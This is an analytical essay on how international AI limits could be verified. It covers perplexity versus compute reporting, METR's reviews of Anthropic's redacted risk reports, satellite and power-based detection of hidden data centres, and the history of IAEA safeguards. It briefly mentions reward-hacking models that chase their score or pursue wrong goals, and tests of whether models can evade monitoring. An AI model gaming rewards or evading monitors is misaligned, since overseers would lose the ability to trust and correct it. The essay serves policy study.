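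Inspectors enforcing a compute limit would also face this difficulty, and changing a reporting form is at least easier than renegotiating a treaty. McCandlish concluded that regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, both of which are harder to report on a form.

### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different number for companies to report. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests tracking how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

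The model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two measures carry the same information, and lower is better for both. OpenAI puts GPT-4's loss at about 0.91. If that figure uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that gave the right token a 40% probability every time would have the same loss. A loss of 0.69 would correspond to 50%.

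Pachocki links new abilities to falling loss. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. At about 0.76, an OpenAI model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

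Measuring a model's loss is attractive for monitoring because better algorithms lower the loss even when compute stays the same. For this reason, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought perplexity was much better than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing his company's loss curve and arguing against basing a limit on loss. His main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its loss.

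IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models on an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss (about 0.904 for the first two and 0.902 for o3), but their index scores were 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

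Kaplan also thinks companies could game a loss limit and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score or pursue the wrong goals. Pachocki had already said that one of the measure's weaknesses is that it doesn't account for later training, and he wanted other measurements used alongside it. They disagree mostly about how much to rely on loss.

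An international version would have further problems. OpenAI calculated its published figures on internal code that outsiders can't use to repeat the test. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and train on different mixtures of data. Under a limit, a developer would benefit from making its model look worse than it was. It could omit from its training data the kind of text the test relied on, and a regulator who saw only the final number couldn't tell.

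Kaplan prefers a combination of capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside the company. He also wants developers to wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor. These measures would probably be better indicators of danger than a loss figure. But most of them require someone to examine the model or the company, which would make them harder to accept than lighter monitoring.

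### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports are an unusually good test of self-reporting, because an outsider reviewed several of them. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR criticized, among other things, the small sample and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. It also noted that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

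The August report led to a more revealing disagreement, over how Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research. The public version called it significant but below a factor of two, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

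Anthropic's public statement was not false, but a reader would probably have taken it to mean something well short of a doubling. METR could correct that impression only because it had seen the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models available in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

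METR then went further, using scores for unreleased models, training records and about 15 interviews. It concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. In staff polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Someone can finish many more experiments a day even if the company's models improve only twice as fast.

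The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the decision made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

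This transparency-security tradeoff arose within one country, between Anthropic and a reviewer it had invited. The company would presumably be even less willing to give the same evidence to a foreign government.

The terms of access matter too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered a different part of the August report and came earlier, was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but a company with something worse to hide could have used that veto or never invited reviewers.

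Some claims have had no outside check. Anthropic announced in November that it would not begin pretraining its next model until January, a delay of six weeks or more. *Same Song, New Ticker*, published on techtrenches.dev, complains that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or will see the run begin. It still argues that the company did move something, because the company's filing for a stock market listing had described a delay, and false statements in such a filing carry legal risk.

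### How defenders can reply

That last detail helps the case for national checks. A company that lies to investors or a regulator may face a penalty, while one that lies in a voluntary report may suffer only embarrassment. Governments can also get information that the public can't. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR assessment. Under California's law, large developers already send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Neither a subpoena nor these summaries would give anything to China.

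Defenders can also point out that self-reporting gave METR a specific claim to test. Without the August report, there would have been no statement about a factor of two to correct. The same report also disclosed a problem that no outsider had forced Anthropic to admit. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one of the company's automated safeguards relating to chemical and biological risks had an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier. Companies that must write such reports regularly have to look for problems of this kind.

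Self-reporting can be a first step toward stronger verification. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress require transparency about automated AI research, including incident reports and whistleblower protection. It would also have the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures, while national AI institutes in other countries build the technical skills. IFP chose steps that would be cheap or useful even if the feared acceleration in AI research never came. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also expects that compute-based verification would have to start with self-reporting or cryptographic audit trails, because advanced checks built into chips would take several years to develop and install.

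These replies are persuasive where a government wants the truth from its own companies, because it can compare their reports with chip records, question their employees and fine them for lying. They are much weaker where the government itself has agreed to a limit and wants to cheat. A company might correctly report a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP to its regulator while engineers trained a larger model at a military site, and the regulator might know about both. The other country would receive a report that looked the same as an honest one, and would need evidence from outside the government it was checking to tell the difference.

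## The case for limits that can be watched from outside

Satellites, trade records and spies can supply some of the evidence that a government is complying with an agreement, without that government's help. An agreement could rely on them by limiting only what each side can observe for itself, such as the number of large data centres, the power they can draw or the chips a country imports. Inspectors would not enter any buildings, and companies would not have to give their records to a rival. The naval treaties between the world wars and the SALT I missile limits of 1972 relied on outside observation.

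An agreement on limits that can be watched from outside would be a closed deal, in Coe and Vaynman's terms. It avoids most of the transparency-security tradeoff, because the monitoring state learns only what it could have learned anyway. But it works only if outside observation is likely enough to catch cheating.

Each state might still have to promise not to interfere with the other's observation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of ten methods, notes that remote sensing needs no formal agreement but would be more effective with a commitment like the one in the START nuclear treaties. For AI, the promise might forbid blinding satellites or covering cooling equipment to hide it. Negotiators would have to distinguish concealment from ordinary design, since substations in China are often inside buildings and some Amazon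 data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside. Armed forces may also have good reasons to put computers underground.

### Satellite and infrared images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group estimates a data centre's computing power from photographs. Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat the units can remove. Since computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, this gives an estimate of the power they use:

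IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit gave almost exactly the same figure. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can produce a much larger error.

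The number of chips is less certain, because analysts usually have to infer the chip type from what the owner was buying at the time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 MW, with computing power equal to about 199,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. It names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

Photographs can also expose false claims. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst checked an April 2025 announcement that the steel structures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that the builders had not finished the foundations. The analyst found that satellites are better at tracking construction than operation, since a finished data centre changes little on the outside. Images taken before the roof goes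 on may show how many rows of racks the building will hold, so a promise not to hide construction could be especially valuable.

Finding a site nobody has mentioned is much harder. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. That was up from the 15% of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cited in July. The catalogue concentrates on large American sites, so most of the remaining capacity is probably uncatalogued rather than hidden.

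Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. They rely on a single open-source test, in which a classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. The table summarises their account of how the evidence weakens as sites get smaller.

| H100s | Power | Appearance from above | Users with similar electricity demand |
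|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant on an unusually small building | Factories, cryptocurrency mines, large campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Millions of American businesses |

A 10,000-chip site, which is at the edge of reliable detection, could train a model large enough for EU or California law to cover. At 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40% use, it could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month and California's of 10^26 in about 290 days. The 10 MW detection limit is for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they thought sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

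Wasil and colleagues thought infrared imaging particularly promising, because heat is hard to mask. They also listed a way round it, which is to pump the heat into a large body of water. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, calculated how well this might work:

warming = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × mixing depth)

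If a site 100 metres wide released 200 MW into a current of 0.17 metres a second, and the heat mixed through 10 metres of water, the water would warm by 200 × 10^6 ÷ (4 × 10^6 × 0.17 × 100 × 10), or about 0.3°C. This is no more than the sea's natural variation. A lake or sheltered inlet would warm more noticeably.

The site's construction would be easier to spot than its heat. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and monitors can track them. The site would also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues therefore think a cheating state would be more likely to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building.

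### Electricity use

A data centre draws a large, steady amount of power, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Utility records could reveal this pattern even if the building looked ordinary. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines can also draw power around the clock. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW.

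Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a site's computation from its energy use. This requires knowing which chips the site has, because some chips do more computation than others with the same energy. According to Epoch AI's figures, each megawatt at Omaha now supports the equivalent of about 840 H100s, but newer chips should raise that to about 2,300 by late 2028.

Monitors also need the electricity records, either from a cooperative utility or through espionage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty, argues that states could share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. But the draft also raises the possibility of inspecting every aluminium smelter to check that none has been secretly converted into a data centre. Ambiguous evidence gathered from outside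 would create pressure for the inspections that this approach is meant to avoid.

A state could keep a site off the power grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough to run a very large cluster.

### Customs, sales and financial records

Customs records can show that a country is importing far more AI chips than its known data centres need, and sales records can show who bought them. Baker and colleagues would also use information from suppliers of the other specialised equipment data centres need. None of these sources shows what the buyer later did with the chips.

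Smuggling makes the records less reliable. Epoch AI describes a US case in which prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China through an intermediary. Customs officers would also miss chips made and used in the same country, since those never cross a border.

Banks could flag large purchases of AI hardware, much as they already report suspected money laundering. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which one bank's report helped uncover an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million. But buyers can hide behind shell companies, and a government that pays a domestic chip maker through a domestic bank may leave nothing for foreign investigators to find. Financial monitoring is more promising against smugglers and private companies than against a state with its own chip industry.

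### Informants and intercepted signals

An informant inside a data centre can report what photographs can't show, including the purpose of a training run. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying informants, as the US does through its programme for reporting securities fraud, which paid $83 million to three people who exposed misconduct at Merrill Lynch. Someone who reported a secret military project to a foreign power would face much greater danger than those three did.

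Intercepted communications reveal limited information about a training run, because the chips exchange their enormous amounts of data over the building's internal network. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the traffic entering and leaving the building is modest, and that operators can disconnect the training network from the outside world. Vibration sensors might help confirm a suspected underground site, but somebody has to place them nearby.

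Hacking could reveal much more, though Harack and colleagues doubt that it would give reliable, continuing access to everything a rival's data centres compute. One side might also be much better at spying than the other. And a government that learned of a violation might keep quiet, because publishing the evidence could expose its source. Commercial satellite images are more useful as public evidence because almost any government can buy them, usually for hundreds or thousands of dollars each, and show them to others.

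### Finding the largest possible hidden stock

Subtracting a country's declared chips from the number it could have acquired gives an upper limit on how many it might be hiding, even when nobody knows where to look. But this estimate depends heavily on how accurate the production and trade records are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has acquired about 2 million AI chips and declares 1.96 million. If the estimate of chips acquired could be wrong by 5% either way, the true total is between 1.9 and 2.1 million, so the country might have declared everything or might be hiding as many as 140,000 chips. If the estimate could be wrong by only 1%, the total is between 1.98 and 2.02 million, and the gap is between 20,000 and 60,000. Monitors would then know that some chips were missing, though those chips might have broken or be sitting in a warehouse.

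The same percentage error in counting chips becomes more dangerous as stocks grow. A 1% error is 20,000 chips in a stock of 2 million, but 200,000 in a stock of 20 million. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from public figures that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and it is far too high to reassure a government worried about a single training run.

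The declared figure could be false too. If a site declared 100,000 chips but held only 80,000, an estimate based on its cooling fans would probably be too imprecise to reveal the missing 20,000, so someone would have to count the chips inside.

Factories can also produce more than they report. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests using national technical means to look for the construction of secret chip factories, but to detect under-reporting at known factories it proposes instruments on the machines, which would require access. The accounting still limits cheating somewhat, because a state cannot use the money and engineers committed to known production for a secret programme.

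*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts that a chip census could not conclusively rule out secret government data centres, partly because governments could pressure companies to falsify their records. It says monitors could probably reduce the unexplained computing power to a level comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. Whether that would be enough depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent.

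### What the outside of a building cannot show

Harack and colleagues conclude that unilateral methods alone cannot reliably verify rules on AI development and use, mainly because the same chips can do many kinds of work. Even a data centre with a known location, power supply and chip count could look the same from orbit whether it was training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions. They also assume that developers can spread one training run across several sites with little loss of efficiency, so the absence of a giant building would be weak evidence that no large run was under way.

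This objection seems decisive against relying on outside observation to enforce a training threshold or a required safety test, but weaker against limits on data centres. Two governments could agree to announce every new data centre above 100 MW before construction, or to cap how many each may build. A hidden site of 5,000 chips would not defeat the purpose of such a deal.

States have accepted uncertainty about compliance when they thought cheating by others would do them little harm. Harack and colleagues say this partly explains why the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. A government that expects one secret training run to give its rival a decisive lead will demand much more certainty.

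Construction also gives monitors time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' study, a project usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. If monitors had an independent 5% chance each month of noticing a forbidden project, they would have about a 60% chance of finding it within 18 months, compared with 14% for a three-month training run. These odds are illustrative and probably too high, since a disguise that works one month is likely to work the next.

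A limit on buildings would constrain computing power less as chips improved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a data centre could quadruple its computing power in three years while staying within a fixed power limit. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the replacement of old chips, which satellites cannot detect because it happens indoors.

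## How IAEA safeguards work and how states bargained over them

The IAEA has more experience with on-site inspection than any other international body. Its inspectors have visited civilian nuclear plants since the early 1960s, and governments have argued for just as long about what the inspectors may see.

IAEA safeguards are meant to detect a state taking nuclear material out of peaceful use, early enough for other governments to act before the state has a bomb. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept them.

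### Accounting for nuclear material

A state first tells the agency what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how the plants that handle it work. Operators then record everything that enters or leaves, and the government sends the agency regular reports. About once a year each operator also measures everything on the site, while inspectors check the results. The agency can then calculate how much is missing:

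material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg, it should have 510 kg left. If the operator finds only 507 kg, the other 3 kg may be stuck in the pipes, may have been taken, or may never have existed because an earlier measurement was wrong.

The agency judges how much a loss matters by using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material a state would need to make one bomb, including what it would waste in the process. The agency also sets goals for how soon inspectors should notice such a loss, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The important part of uranium is uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of the natural metal. Enrichment raises that share, to about 90% for weapons.

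| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These amounts are conventions. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long thought the agency's figures too high.

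Inspectors rarely measure everything in a store. They can work out how large a random sample they need:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here n is the number of items to measure, N is the number in the store, d is the number a cheat would have to empty to collect one significant quantity, and β (beta) is the risk the agency will accept of missing the theft. In a store of 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a cheat would have to empty four cans. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four must measure about 88 cans. If a 50% chance is enough, they need to measure only 32. The agency's choice of assurance level therefore depends partly on its budget.

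Material that flows through a plant as liquid or powder is harder to account for. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. With a typical measurement error of about 1%, the annual balance would be uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Using that balance, the agency could have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, only if the loss exceeded about 260 kg. At such plants, the agency balances the accounts more often and adds instruments that monitor the process.

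### Seals, cameras and dust

Seals and cameras save inspectors from repeating the count at every visit. A seal shows whether anybody has opened a container, and a camera above a storage pool records whether anybody has moved the fuel. Inspectors call this unbroken record between visits continuity of knowledge. If a camera fails or a state removes one, inspectors can lose that continuity. They then have to measure the material again, and they may never establish what happened during the gap.

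Environmental sampling can reveal undeclared work. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse dust particles too small to see. A single particle can show the uranium's enrichment level. In January 2023, samples from Iran's underground plant at Fordow contained particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%. Iran blamed brief fluctuations in the enrichment process.

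Most visits are routine inspections of declared plants. If the agency thinks a state's information is inadequate, it can also request a special inspection, which may cover other places. It has used this power only twice. The first time was in 1992, when Romania's new government invited inspectors to look at what its predecessor had done. The second was in 1993, in North Korea, which had said it separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, although laboratory analysis pointed to several operations. The agency asked to visit two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

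### What the agency does with its findings

The agency's staff report to its Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a 2025 commentary from a British defence think tank, stresses that the staff do technical work, while the Board's members vote as governments with their own interests. The Board can find a state in breach of its agreement and refer it to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot force states to comply.

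Cases can therefore stay open for years. In 2011 the Board found Syria in breach over a secret reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier. The agency settled its remaining questions only after the Assad government fell. *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, credited the new government's openness for this in a September 2026 speech.

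In 2025 the IAEA carried out almost 3,000 field checks at more than 1,400 sites, about two per site, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian report on the agency's annual safeguards statement. The agency also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, collected nearly 1,000 samples, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It does this with a few hundred inspectors. Its regular safeguards budget was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s, which is small for a system that covers most of the world's civilian nuclear industry.

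### Inspecting one plant at a time

Under the IAEA's Statute, which came into force in 1957, the agency applies safeguards to projects it has assisted. It also applies them to arrangements between states, and to a state's own nuclear activities, when the states involved ask. For assisted projects, the Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", which is broader than almost anything governments later agreed to.

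Few governments wanted inspectors with so much freedom. India argued during the negotiations that safeguards would keep poorer countries dependent on the nuclear powers, which would face no inspections themselves. The Soviet Union was also hostile until about 1963. The agency's first safeguards rules, in 1961, applied only to small reactors. A broader set, INFCIRC/66, followed in 1965, and the Board soon extended it to reprocessing plants and fuel factories.

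These agreements covered particular plants, fuel or equipment, usually because the exporting country had made inspection a condition of the sale. A government could run an inspected reactor it had bought abroad and an uninspected one it had built itself. India, Pakistan and Israel still have such agreements.

### What industrial states won in 1972

The NPT called for much wider safeguards, covering all the peaceful nuclear material of every member without nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and other countries with growing nuclear industries worried that inspectors from competing countries might take industrial secrets home. American and British companies would face no such risk, because the treaty did not require countries that already had nuclear weapons to accept inspections. In December 1967 President Johnson tried to answer this complaint by offering to open American civilian plants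 to the agency, and Britain made a similar offer two days later.

Researchers at Karlsruhe in West Germany argued that inspectors could follow nuclear material without knowing how a plant worked. Inspectors could measure what went in and what came out at a few "strategic points", using instruments where possible. The NPT's preamble endorses this principle, and governments built the model safeguards agreement for NPT members around it. They negotiated that agreement in Vienna in 1970 and 1971, and the IAEA published it in 1972 as INFCIRC/153.

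On routine visits under INFCIRC/153, inspectors may see the accounting records and go only to the agreed strategic points. The agency must ask for no more information than it needs. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors have to study the drawings on the state's premises. The state can also reject individual inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 with several of the most experienced. The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. It gives a week's notice at most others, though it may make some visits unannounced.

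The negotiators even put a ceiling on inspectors' time. For those same sensitive plants, apart from reactors and sealed stores, it is:

maximum inspection days per year = 30 × √E

E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is greater, in units that equal kilograms for plutonium. Inspection is counted in days of work by one inspector. A plant with 400 kg of plutonium may receive up to 600 days a year, and one with 1,600 kg up to 1,200, so four times as much plutonium only doubles the limit. The limit is never below 450 days, which matters only for smaller plants. For a reactor, it is 50 days.

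This won over the main doubters. West Germany ratified the NPT in 1975 and Japan in 1976. The agency gained the right to follow nuclear material through a country's entire civilian industry. In principle the agreement also covered material that a state had not declared. But under its procedures, inspectors went to the sites the state had declared and had little chance of finding material elsewhere.

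### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA inspected regularly. Its inspectors had checked the declared reactor fuel there but had no routine access to the buildings nearby. According to RUSI's commentary, this failure damaged the agency's credibility in Washington. In 2003 the agency reported, correctly, that it had found no revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, but the United States still invaded.

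The Board could make some reforms without a new agreement. From 1992 it asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Before that, states normally had to report a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agency also began to use environmental samples and satellite images. Wider access needed each state's consent, so in 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement for granting that access.

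A state that accepts the protocol must also report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as research on enrichment and the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment. It must describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit any of these buildings at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already inspecting the site. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country. With such powers, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have entered the neighbouring buildings.

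Governments again negotiated limits. The agency may not use the protocol to check everything a state reports "mechanistically or systematically". A state can also insist on managed access, which lets it shield commercially sensitive information and information that might help somebody build a bomb. It might cover equipment, switch off screens or choose the inspectors' route through a building. But it can't use these arrangements to stop the agency from doing what is necessary to determine whether undeclared nuclear work is taking place.

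Brazil reached a similar compromise in 2004 without signing the protocol. It had put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende plant, saying it wanted to protect their design. After months of argument, the agency agreed to leave the centrifuges covered, and inspectors checked the surrounding pipes and the uranium going in and out. This was close to the Karlsruhe idea of 30 years earlier. The approach works when inspectors need to check material, because they can do that without seeing the machine.

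States that accept the protocol can get fewer routine inspections once the agency is satisfied that they have no undeclared nuclear activity. Reaching that conclusion can take years. Of the 138 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in 2025, the agency concluded that 75 had all their nuclear material in peaceful use, Sada El-Balad reported. For the other 63, it could vouch only for the declared material because it was still assessing whether there was anything else.

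### Who has accepted which agreement

| Agreement | States in 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement (INFCIRC/153) | 182 | All nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement with Additional Protocol | 138 of those 182 | The same material, with wider information and access |
| Agreement on particular items (INFCIRC/66) | 3 | Specified plants, fuel and equipment |
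| Voluntary offer | 5 | Civilian plants that the state makes available |

The agreements in the table cover 190 states. The IAEA counted 191 states with agreements in force in June 2025 because it included North Korea, which expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009. By the same count, 144 states had an Additional Protocol and 47 did not. The 144 include India and the five recognised nuclear powers, whose versions are narrower than the standard one.

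The European Union called a comprehensive agreement with a protocol the current standard of verification in EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, delivered to the Board in June 2026. Several countries with substantial nuclear programmes disagree. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further obligations until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuges and its nuclear-powered submarine project. Argentina has not accepted a protocol either, and both countries point to the joint agency through which they have inspected each other since the early 1990s. Egypt objects to accepting more inspections while Israel remains outside the NPT.

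Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the terms voluntarily until 2006, and again under the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited its programme in return for sanctions relief. It stopped in February 2021 under a law meant to pressure the United States to lift the sanctions it had reimposed.

The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) accept safeguards only by voluntary offer. Each lists civilian plants that the agency may inspect, and the agency chooses a few. Sada El-Balad reports that, for 2025, the agency concluded that safeguarded material at the selected plants had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn by the states, as their agreements allow. A non-nuclear state that withdrew material from safeguards in the same way could face a finding of non-compliance.

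This inequality was part of the NPT bargain, and it makes the number of agreements limited evidence of states' willingness to accept inspections. The 182 states with comprehensive agreements include none of the five recognised nuclear powers. Two of those powers, the United States and China, also lead in AI, and neither has ever had to open its whole civilian nuclear industry to the agency.

### Access to Iran after the strikes

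Iran was restricting inspections before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. When it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, it also stopped giving early notice of new plants and closed its centrifuge workshops to the agency. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had not cooperated over undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June.

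The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged plants that autumn, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the Board demanded that Iran account for its uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

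The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its inspections once more. In June Grossi said inspectors would visit Iran, but Iran replied that this would happen only after a final peace deal, as WNYC's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran* reported. Between the February attacks and mid-November, the agency inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power station, in June and September.

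The most serious gap in the IAEA's knowledge concerns 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. That is between ten and eleven significant quantities, the basis for the common estimate of ten bombs. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but by late November 2026 nobody from the agency had seen it for more than 17 months.

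Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). If Iran had kept reporting new plants as soon as it decided to build them, inspectors might have known the plant's location before the war.

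### Whether inspections helped the attackers

Iranian officials have blamed the agency for the strikes. Two weeks after the first attack, Iran International's *Iran accuses IAEA chief of enabling strikes on nuclear sites* (2025) reported that Araghchi had accused Grossi of having "directly facilitated" the Board's resolution. Iran also claimed that the agency had passed information to Israel. In November 2025 Grossi called this accusation "lies", according to The Jerusalem Post (2025), and said that the attacked sites, and much of what happened inside them, were public knowledge.

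Grossi's reply is plausible. RUSI's commentary points out that Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for attacking, and no public evidence shows that the agency gave Israel secrets. Israel has certainly given information to the agency. According to The Jerusalem Post, much of what the agency knows about Iran's programme came from documents that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018.

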